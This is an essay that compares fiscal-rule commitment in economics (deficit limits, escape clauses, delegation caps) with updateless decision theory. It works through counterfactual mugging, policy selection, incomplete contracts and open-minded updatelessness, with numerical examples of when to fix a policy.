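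Governments choose when to adopt rules, which makes it hard to measure how much the rules help. Oxford Economics finds that budgets, leaving out interest payments, improve by 1.1 percent of GDP in the three years before adoption and worsen by the same amount in the two years after, so the estimated effect depends heavily on when the comparison starts. López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou try to get round this by using compliance in similar countries to predict compliance in each one. They find that keeping to the 3 percent deficit limit improves budgets, while rules with a stronger legal basis, independent monitoring or clear sanctions do no better. But similar countries often have booms at the same time, and a boom makes compliance easier and improves the budget regardless of the rule.

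The clearest evidence of bias comes from Italian towns. In 1999 the national government limited their deficits, and in 2001 it exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 people. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016), by Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano, compares towns just below and just above this size. Mayors' pay also changes at 5,000, so the paper measures how the gap between the two groups changed after 2001. The exempt towns ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes. National shocks hit towns of 4,900 and 5,100 people alike, so bad luck does not explain the difference. The effect was larger where the mayor could stand for re-election and where more parties sat on the council, as expected if politics caused the borrowing.

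The study shows that the rule restrained a bias, but it does not measure what the larger towns lost by being unable to borrow in a real emergency. National governments usually rely on escape clauses for such emergencies. The EU activated its general escape clause in March 2020 and kept it active until the start of 2024, although its economy had regained its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices were a second reason to extend it. Governments would have supported the extension whether they wanted to postpone painful cuts or thought cuts would do real harm.

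Penalties are meant to discourage needless breaches, but the EU has never imposed a meaningful one on any country, and six eurozone countries are currently under its excessive deficit procedure. In Halac and Yared's model, a limit without a credible penalty restrains nobody, so frequent breaches in Europe are weak evidence against strict limits that are enforced. In July 2025, EU governments also activated another escape clause, a temporary exemption for defence spending, for 15 countries.

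## How an updateless agent differs from the economists' planner

Governments often drop a fiscal rule because, when the time comes, keeping it no longer looks worthwhile. An updateless agent would keep to its policy even then, as long as that policy was best according to its prior. Decision theorists often explain this behaviour with a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

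### Counterfactual mugging

An honest and very accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. (In Nesov's version the prize is $10,000.) You learn about this only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet the predictor again.

Paying now costs you $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An updateless agent therefore pays. An agent that updates on the coin toss before choosing will refuse, so it would have received nothing on heads.

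Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability q, the expected value in advance is 500q − 50 for paying and 500(1 − q) for refusing, so paying is better when q exceeds 55 percent.

The standard result that someone who follows Bayes' rule will stick to her plan does not apply here, because what the agent would do if the coin landed tails determines what it receives if the coin lands heads.

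*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game that needs no such predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about how Alice plays, then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it brings her loss to zero. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25, so an updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden.

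An updateless agent must compare policies instead of single acts, and, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, it must also leave its observation out of the comparison. An agent that compares policies after treating tails as certain will value the policy of paying at −$100 and refuse.

### Insurance and early news

Paying the predictor resembles buying insurance. A homeowner who has no fire loses her premium, yet she doesn't conclude that she was wrong to insure. But an insurer collects the premium before anyone knows whether there will be a fire. The predictor is like an insurer that asks for the premium after a year without a fire, and compensates fire victims only if they would have paid after such a year. Insurance also usually costs more than it pays out on average, so people buy it because they dislike risk, whereas the predictor's offer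 is attractive even to someone indifferent to risk.

A reply to Nesov's post gives a more familiar case. Only two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one of them for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Many people would pay him. Another reader objects that paying Bob is an investment in your continuing relationship with him. The predictor's offer removes that motive, which is why people who agree about repaying Bob still disagree about whether to pay the predictor.

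The difference in timing between the insurer and the predictor matters a great deal to ordinary people. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that early public news can destroy insurance. Suppose one farmer will harvest 150 in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, and another the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the farmers can agree to share, and each is then sure of 100. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who expects 150 will not share. With logarithmic utility, an even gamble between 150 and 50 is worth only as much as a certain 86.6, so each farmer would give up as much as 13.4 to keep the forecaster quiet.

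Hirshleifer adds that news can improve production. If the forecast let both farmers raise their harvests by more than about 15 percent, they would welcome it despite losing their insurance. News that arrives after they have traded does them no harm.

Two updateless farmers who could predict each other well would not need to silence the forecaster. Each would share after hearing the forecast, because sharing was the better policy before it and the other farmer's willingness to share depends on it. They could use the forecast to plant the right crop and still divide the harvest. Hirshleifer did not consider such farmers, so this is an inference from his model. It suggests that early news does harm because people who hear it abandon a bargain they would have wanted to make beforehand.

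### Comparing the premises

The economic models and updateless choice start from different assumptions about the later self.

| | Economists' planner | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the later self may want to depart from the plan | Present bias, other aims, or expectations that are already fixed | An observation has changed its probabilities |
| What keeps it to the plan | Locked accounts, contracts, penalties or reputation | Its own way of choosing |
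| What the plan can depend on | Facts that outsiders can verify | Anything the agent can foresee observing |

**Values and probabilities.** The tempted saver undervalues the future by a factor β. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values a dollar equally before and after the toss, so nothing corresponds to β. Its probabilities change instead. Before the toss, it gives the $1,000 and the $100 a weight of one half each, and after seeing tails it gives them weights of zero and one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar change in an agent that considers only what its act will cause from now on. That agent's preferences stay the same, but what it is trying to maximise changes over time.

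Evidence about the strength of people's temptations is therefore of little use in deciding how firmly an updateless agent should bind itself. The closest analogue in economics is the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, whose values also stay the same throughout. An updateless government would refuse to build levees, and people who understood this would build their houses elsewhere.

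An updateless agent doesn't need anyone to enforce its policy, so McCallum's worry about who will enforce a central bank's mandate doesn't apply to it. Nesov considers a contract under which you lose $1,000 to a third party if you refuse to pay the predictor. It would work like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes, but you would have to sign it before the toss. An updateless agent would pay without the contract or any advance notice.

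The agent does need others to be able to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost an AI system $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The virus would hurt him too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. A system that decides after the release pays, because that loses less than refusing. A system with a policy of refusing avoids the threat if he predicts it correctly. If he misjudges it and releases the virus, it refuses anyway and loses $150 million. If he always threatens systems that would pay, refusing is the better policy unless he would make this mistake more than two thirds of the time.

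**Information.** An economist's rule often leaves out useful information because no court could verify it. An updateless agent's policy can depend on anything the agent expects to be able to observe. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent choosing among policies can always choose the policy of responding to each observation in the ordinary way. Judged by its prior, the agent therefore loses nothing by choosing a policy first.

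In the inflation example, a rule that depends on the shock does better than discretion or a zero-inflation rule, but the bank normally can't use such a rule if only it sees the shock. An updateless bank could follow the rule provided wage setters knew how the bank chose, even if they didn't observe the shock themselves. The bank would even lower inflation after a good shock, when doing nothing would look better.

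Halac and Yared's trade-off between commitment and flexibility requires both a bias and private information. An updateless agent has no such bias towards its own plan, and it can make its policy depend on what it will privately observe. The trade-off therefore largely disappears for empirical facts that the agent can foresee, as it does for a planner whose shocks outsiders can verify. This conclusion combines their conditions with the definition of updateless choice, and neither literature states it.

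### Whose prior?

The conclusion holds only relative to the agent's prior. Another reply to Nesov describes a case in which you might instead meet a being that rewards those who would refuse the mugger. If both prizes are $1,000, refusing is the better policy if the chance of meeting this being instead of the mugger exceeds 9 in 29, or about 31 percent. An updateless agent with a mistaken estimate of that chance would keep following the wrong policy.

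The prior may also come from somebody else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that if a designer gives an agent a prior, the prior is part of the agent. The designer has to evaluate the prior along with the rest of the agent, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's policy by that prior. Suppose the agent's prior treats the coin as fair, but the designer knows that it lands heads only 5 percent of the time. By the designer's probabilities, the policy of paying is worth −$45, so the agent and the designer disagree about what to do even though they want the same thing. A designer who may have chosen the wrong prior therefore has a reason to keep some way of correcting it, even if the agent sees no conflict between its earlier and later selves.

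### Mathematics the agent has not yet done

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. To an agent that has not computed the digit, paying still seems worth $450. But, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, a standard probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If the digit is odd, an agent with such a prior is certain of this from the start and values paying at −$100. Ignoring later observations does not help, because the agent was never uncertain about the digit.

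Real agents are uncertain about mathematics until they have worked it out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this logical uncertainty and asks how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. One answer, logical induction, treats each statement of arithmetic as a share whose price changes as a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. But the agent must still decide which day's prices to use when it chooses a policy.

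Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as the weather, from discovery, which requires somebody to act. One of his examples of discovery is the millionth digit of π. An agent might need to compute such a digit for some other purpose. But if it then lets the answer guide every choice, it will refuse to pay when the digit is odd, and a predictor that foresees this will give it nothing when the digit is even.

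For a single digit that the agent has thought about, it can easily solve the problem by resolving to pay if the predictor asks and using the digit freely for everything else. But it cannot do this for all the mathematics it might learn. A complete policy has to cover every combination of observations, and even 30 observations with two possible results each have more than a billion combinations. The usual models avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can work out all the consequences at the start.

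*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) argues that commitment works differently when an agent will learn mathematical facts rather than empirical ones. With empirical facts, the agent at the beginning can choose a simple policy that it understands, and its later selves can follow it without further thought. With mathematical facts, the later selves are smarter than the first one, which cannot hold a policy for everything they may prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to it. Garrabrant therefore sees the problem as one of delegation, in which a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one that it does not understand. Demski and Garrabrant say that the first agent has all the power because it decides what its successor will be like, but that the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent.

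This brings back the economists' problem of private information in a new form. Even a successor that doesn't want to deceive its predecessor may depart from the plan, either for a good reason that the predecessor could not have understood or because it no longer understands why the plan was worth keeping.

Proofs offer a partial solution, though Garrabrant does not discuss it. A proof is often much easier to check than to find, so the predecessor could permit a departure only if the successor proves a particular statement, much as Halac and Yared use audits. But the predecessor has to know which statement to ask for, and a proof of it does not settle what the predecessor would have wanted the successor to do in response.

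### Situations nobody could describe

Demski and Garrabrant write that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations." Economists have faced a similar problem with contracts, and some found that it matters less than one might expect.

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) gives a simple example. A buyer will need some good next year, but neither she nor the seller can describe it yet. They know only that the right good will be worth, say, 100 to her and that any other will be worthless. They can agree that the seller will propose a good then, and that she will either accept it and pay 100 or reject it and pay nothing. This gives the seller a reason to propose the right good, even though the contract doesn't describe it.

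*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) shows how the contract can induce the buyer to reveal the good's value if that is also uncertain. Suppose the good is worth 100 to her but she says 60. The seller can challenge her by offering her the choice to buy the good for 80 or not buy it. A buyer who valued it at 60 would decline, so her decision to buy exposes the lie, and she has to pay the seller a fine. If a challenge fails, the seller pays a fine twice as large to a third party, so he challenges only when she has lied.

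Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, people who cannot describe future events can contract as well as people who can. They must be able to assign probabilities to their future payoffs, and they must either be able to rule out renegotiation or be averse to risk. The contract's terms must also be the same for any two events that would leave everyone with the same preferences.

That last condition can fail for insurance. In one of their examples, one of two people will be lucky and the other equally unlucky. They will then be able to take one of two actions, one that cancels the difference in luck and one that doubles it. Beforehand, both want to cancel the difference. Afterwards, the unlucky person still does, but the lucky one wants to double it. If they could not describe the actions in advance, a court can see that they now prefer different actions, but not which of them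 is asking for the insurance they both wanted. Whichever person the contract favours, they end up doubling the difference half the time.

The condition also fails when a detail that nobody cares about is evidence of effort. Suppose a widget turns out blue if the worker tried hard and red if he did not. A contract that ties pay to colour can reward effort without exposing him to risk. If nobody can foresee the colours, his pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which is partly luck.

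Counterfactual mugging resembles the insurance example. Once the coin has landed tails, the $1,000 no longer affects anything the agent can gain or lose, so an agent whose policy was to consider only its remaining payoffs would refuse. To cover such cases, the policy has to refer to what might have happened, which is hard to do for a kind of situation the agent has never imagined. Maskin and Tirole were writing about contracts between two parties, so this application of their result is an inference.

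Unlike a party to a contract, an updateless successor is willing to do what its predecessor would have wanted, so nobody has to use fines to make it tell the truth. But if the predecessor had never conceived of the situation, which philosophers call a case of awareness growth, its prior may not imply what it would have wanted. Maskin concedes that his argument relies heavily on people's ability to foresee their payoffs, and that this may be too much to expect.

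### What a cap would require

An agent that cannot write a complete policy might still limit its successor's choices, as Holmström's planner does. But the formulas for the best limit require information the agent may not have.

The planner has to know the size of the agent's bias, but the direction can matter less. If all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the bias is 0.3 in an unknown direction, she can let the agent choose anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Her expected loss is 0.054, the same as under the best cap when she knows the bias is upwards. A smarter successor, however, may agree with its predecessor in almost every situation but depart enormously from its wishes in a few that the predecessor cannot identify.

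The best cap also depends on how likely each state is, and an agent can hardly put probabilities on discoveries it lacks the concepts to describe. Recent work on delegation relaxes the requirement that the planner know these probabilities, but it still assumes the planner knows the range of actions and at least an upper limit on the bias.

Finally, a cap only makes sense if actions can be ordered from less to more, as budgets and tariffs can. Choices such as whether to pay a predictor, sign an agreement or rewrite one's own code have no such order. The predecessor could list the permitted actions, but only those it can describe. It could instead limit something measurable, such as how much money the successor may spend. That would prevent some expensive mistakes, but it would also prevent some expensive actions that the predecessor would have welcomed, and it would not prevent harmful actions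 that cost little.

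## How early an updateless agent should fix its policy

An agent that cannot describe its successor's choices well enough to limit them can still learn more before it binds anyone. Learning would improve the prior it uses to choose its policy, but the agent might also lose bargains open only to agents that do not yet know how things turned out.

### Fixing the policy at once

An updateless agent pays the predictor in counterfactual mugging only if it fixed its policy while it still gave heads some probability. Learning any other fact before fixing its policy can make it miss a bargain in the same way. If the agent has already ruled out a possibility, it won't choose a policy that makes sacrifices for the version of itself in that possibility, so that version can't rely on it. This is the main argument for fixing the policy before learning anything.

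Deciding early also keeps more options open. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) points out that an agent that decides early can still postpone the rest of the decision, while one that decides late cannot go back. The widget firm, for example, would have lost nothing by adopting the policy "build only if the price rises" at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of decision theories, argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. In his view, information can hurt the agent only if somebody punishes it for having learned something, and the punisher would lose by doing so.

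A small change to the mugging shows what he means. Suppose the prize is only $200, and before the predictor asks for $100, the agent gets a hint about the coin that is right 75 percent of the time. Always paying has an expected value of $50 before the hint arrives. If the predictor asks what the agent would do on tails after receiving the same hint, refusing only after a hint of tails is worth $62.50, so the agent should use the hint. If the predictor instead imagines a world where the coin landed tails and the hint was drawn afresh, that policy is worth only $12.50, and the agent should always pay. Looking at the hint does no harm in either case, but the agent needs to know how the predictor works to tell whether it should act on the hint.

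An agent that updates would also want to change its own design, because before the coin toss in the original mugging it would gain $450 on average by rewriting itself to be updateless. It is less clear whether an updateless agent would leave its own design alone, and *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) notes that this was still a conjecture. *Understanding Trust*, also by Demski, offers some first results on when agents would keep their own design, but only as mathematical sketches.

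### Deciding what to act on

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, agrees that an updateless agent may look at any information, but objects that it must decide in advance which of its later acts will depend on what it finds. If an act depends on a fact, the agent can respond well to that fact, but other agents may be able to use the fact to influence what it does. For example, a driver who swerves whenever the other driver goes straight avoids every crash, but gives other drivers a reason to go straight. Soto argues that this conflict between learning and strategic advantage arises for every piece of information, including mathematical facts.

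Being updateless doesn't settle the conflict. An agent that could learn three facts can commit to ignoring any combination of them, so it has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. Updatelessness leaves that choice open, and each agent's prior determines it, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), Soto concludes that the problem has no general solution. An agent can know which information to use only if it has thought about that information at length, in which case the information has already influenced it, or if it happened to start with the right prior.

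Demski's 2024 essay shows what can go wrong if the agent fixes its whole policy at the start. Suppose the predictor comes back every week about the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks for $100 each time. Had the coin landed heads, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up $100. Under a prior that treats the coin as fair, paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so the updateless agent pays forever and has lost $10,400 after two years.

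That may be the right policy if the prior is sound. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior includes some strange worlds. Demski imagines one run by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers on Earth. An agent that gave this world enough weight at the start would keep refusing, no matter how much it later learned about Earth.

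One remedy Demski considers is to let the commitment date move forward. At each moment, the agent follows the policy that looked best by the beliefs it held at an earlier date, which advances without limit. If that date lags a year behind, the agent pays the weekly predictor 52 times and then stops. Judged before the toss, this is worth $257,400, since heads would have brought 52 prizes. Paying forever would be worth more, but an agent with a moving date will eventually stop obeying the lizards too. Demski doesn't endorse this as a rule for all rational agents. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that the agent would be ignoring a good reason to pay, and Demski answers that a reason from the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust.

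Others would have the agent update on everything it calculates but stay updateless about what it observes, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay when the predictor uses a digit of π that the agent has already computed, but such cases may be rare. Soto doubts that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and he sees no guarantee that other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they had thought things through.

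### Choosing a policy partway through

Policy selection, the method in Demski's 2017 post, puts the date at an intermediate stage of reasoning. It uses logical induction, in which an agent's beliefs about mathematics improve the longer it computes. Suppose the agent can compute for n steps before it has to act. It pauses after a much smaller number of steps, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n, and chooses the policy p with the highest

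E[U | policy = p]

according to its beliefs at that stage. It then computes for the full n steps and does whatever p prescribes, given its later beliefs. The policy can be as simple as "take the act that looks best at the end", so most of the thinking can still happen late. The agent also tries a policy at random from time to time, which lets it learn how different policies work out.

Suppose n is a million. If f is the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps, and if f is the square root, after 1,000. Suppose also that the predictor uses a digit of π that takes 500 steps to compute. After 20 steps, the agent doesn't know the digit and adopts a policy of paying. After 1,000 steps, it knows the digit and will refuse to pay if the digit is odd. But an agent that has reasoned for only 20 steps knows very little about anything else, so its policy may be foolish in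 other ways. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. A function f that grows more slowly handles more of these cases, but the agent takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

The right stage also depends on how much computing power the agent's predictor has. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. In one version, the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out what is in the closed box. Once it has done so, taking both boxes looks better. The predictor cannot follow this late reasoning, but it can follow a policy the agent chose early enough, so an agent that has already settled on taking only the closed box gets the million.

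Changing when the agent fixes its policy doesn't prevent every failure. In another of Demski's examples, a troll destroys a bridge exactly when the agent is making one of its random trials. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and crossing when the troll destroys the bridge is worth 0. The agent could cross safely by choosing to, but Demski sketches a proof that would convince it otherwise. With a slower f, the agent only takes longer to find the proof.

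Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage to choose how to use the early one. Soto replied that each extra stage better protects the agent against learning too much, but gives more power to a stage with too little information. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski wants the agent to make decisions "at the earliest stage where they can be sensibly made", but has no definition of "sensibly". Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can reconsider only if the policy allows it. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (Diffractor, 2024) asks which matters an agent should leave to its past self and which to its future self when it will observe things it never planned for. Diffractor reports some progress but is still confused.

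A comment on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (2026) proposes that an early policy makes good use of coordination that already exists, such as that between an agent's own possible selves, but does not help agents that have never considered each other to start cooperating. To start cooperating, each agent has to let some shared computation, such as a contract, influence what it does, and this is a form of updating. An agent that fixed its whole policy at the start might therefore coordinate with its possible selves but miss agreements with other agents.

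### When the agent thinks of something new

An agent may also fix its policy without having thought of a possibility that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Her payoff is 0 if she wins, −1 if she swerves when he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she will go straight whatever he does, and otherwise goes straight. A crazy opponent always goes straight. Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy.

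If Alice always goes straight, she beats normal opponents and crashes into crazy ones, so her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve when her opponent goes straight, both kinds go straight and she gets −1. Always going straight is therefore better if p is below 0.1.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always going straight and expects him to swerve. When he goes straight instead, she thinks of the possibility for the first time. If she is what Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, she ignores this awareness growth and keeps to her plan, even though she may be about to crash. A closed-minded agent cannot always keep to its plan, for example if it discovers a rule that makes the planned act impossible.

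An open-minded agent resets its prior. Alice asks what probability p she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that was best under that prior. An agent that updates on what it has just seen will swerve whenever the other driver goes straight, but open-minded Alice goes straight if she decides that p should have been 0.05 and swerves if she decides on 0.2.

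A normal opponent can exploit this. If he knows that she would settle on 0.2, he goes straight to make her think of crazy opponents, and she swerves. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have made him swerve.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two kinds of open-mindedness, which they call ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. An ex-ante optimal agent always follows the policy that is best under its reset prior, among those consistent with its past actions. An unexploitable agent does the same unless switching policy would reward an opponent for having widened the agent's awareness, in which case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before. The table gives Alice's expected payoffs under the reset prior.

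| Reset prior p | Closed-minded | Ex-ante optimal | Unexploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

In this game the unexploitable agent behaves just like the closed-minded one. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. When p is 0.2, Alice loses by giving way to the 80 percent of opponents who are normal, but she gains more by avoiding a crash with the other 20 percent.

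Kokotajlo objects that this leaves the commitment race in place, because agents can still gain by being the first to act in ways that others have not imagined. The reply is that Alice does only what she would have chosen if she had been aware of everything from the start. How well this protects her depends on how she resets her prior. Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference, which would give normal and crazy opponents a probability of one half each. If an agent used this principle for every new idea, any opponent could make it swerve by doing something it had never considered. If Alice instead estimates how often crazy opponents really arise, a normal opponent can exploit her only when crazy ones are common enough to justify swerving.

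Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for awareness growth, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. The rule doesn't determine how much weight the new possibility should get, so Alice can't use it to set p. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers an economic model in which one party can make another aware of new possibilities. An opponent may do this on purpose, so the person made aware should ask which of the new possibilities fit his incentives for doing so. This doesn't help Alice much, because normal and crazy opponents both have reason to go straight.

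An agent can also doubt its prior without having overlooked anything. Demski imagines designers who want an AI system to use the prior that humans really hold, but can only narrow it down to two candidates. A policy based on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic when judged by the correct one, so the designers would want the system to find out which is correct and use it. Demski argues that anyone unsure which prior to endorse is in the same position.

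### How likely the chance to commit is to survive

The Chicken example can also show when it is worth learning more before committing. Suppose Alice has already thought of crazy opponents and puts p at 0.05. If she commits to going straight now, she expects −0.5. If she first learns which kind of opponent she faces and can still commit, she goes straight against a normal one and swerves for a crazy one, so she expects −0.05. But while she is finding out, her opponent may commit to going straight, in which case she has to swerve and gets −1. Let q be the probability that her chance to commit survives. Waiting is then worth

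−0.05q − (1 − q)

which is better than −0.5 if q is above about 0.53. For any p below 0.1, she should wait if q is greater than (1 − 10p)/(1 − p).

| Probability that he is crazy | Value of committing now | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.08 | −0.8 | 0.22 |

If p is above 0.1, she would not commit to going straight on what she knows now, so she loses nothing by waiting.

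The first row is the most worrying because an agent that has never thought of crazy opponents behaves as if p were zero, so it sees no reason to wait, although it has the most to learn. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its beliefs may be incomplete but does not know what is missing. Such an agent could assign a 5 percent probability to kinds of opponent it hasn't imagined. If they would do as much damage as crazy ones, it should wait whenever q is above 0.53. But it has to guess both the probability and the damage with very little evidence.

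The calculation also assumes that Alice can find out the truth. If a normal opponent can pass for a crazy one with probability s, the required q rises to 0.53/(1 − s). When s is 0.3, the required q is 0.75, and when s is above about 0.47, waiting is never better. Waiting for facts that an opponent cannot fake, such as how much damage a crash would do, is therefore safer than waiting for evidence about his character.

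An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, it would need at least one of three reasons: open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent fears that it will come to hold beliefs or values it now rejects, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. The third reason could apply if opponents find a fixed policy easier to predict. Becoming closed-minded would then make the agent's commitments more effective, but the agent would have to do it before knowing what it might later think of.

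### Caps, escape clauses and delays

With a cap, Alice might commit only in disputes where the loss from a crash would be no more than a set amount. If p is 0.05, always going straight is better as long as that loss is less than 20. If she fears that p could be as high as 0.1, a limit of 10 would be safer. But the caps on budgets and tariffs rely on nobody choosing the state of the world to get around them. An opponent who knows Alice's limit can raise the stakes above it, and she will then give way. She could make an exception for stakes that he raised himself, but only if she could tell that he had raised them.

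Open-mindedness works like an escape clause that applies when the agent thinks of something new. The clause that let governments suspend the gold standard in wartime was hard to abuse, since no government would start a war just to use it. Open-mindedness is easier to abuse, because an opponent can give Alice a new idea whenever it suits him.

Economists would attach a penalty to stop a tempted government from using the clause too often. A penalty would not help Alice, because it is meant to correct a bias, and by her own reset prior she has none. If using the clause lowered her payoff by an extra 1, she would swerve only when p was above 0.2. At a p of 0.15 she would go straight and expect −1.5, when swerving without the penalty would have given her −1. A designer who thinks she sets her priors badly might still want a penalty, but a better safeguard might be something like an audit, so that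 the clause applied only if she could confirm the new possibility without relying on whoever raised it.

Demski's moving commitment date resembles the notice period for inflation targets in Clayton and Schaab's model. The notice period loses nothing there, because the bank and the government disagree only about the present. The updateless agent's earlier and later selves also disagree about the future. Before the toss, the agent wanted to pay the weekly predictor forever. If it will stop paying after a year, it can earn only a year of prizes.

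A delay measured in days or years may also do little to restrain an agent that thinks quickly. Two years' notice may restrain a government, but a fast reasoner could work out its opponent's whole strategy in the first second. The delay's value to Alice depends on whether anyone can commit in the meantime. If she alone has to wait, the delay lowers q and may leave her worse off than committing at once. If nobody can commit until the period ends and she can still commit first when it does, q is 1, and her expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.05. But her opponent would have to give up his own chance to commit first.
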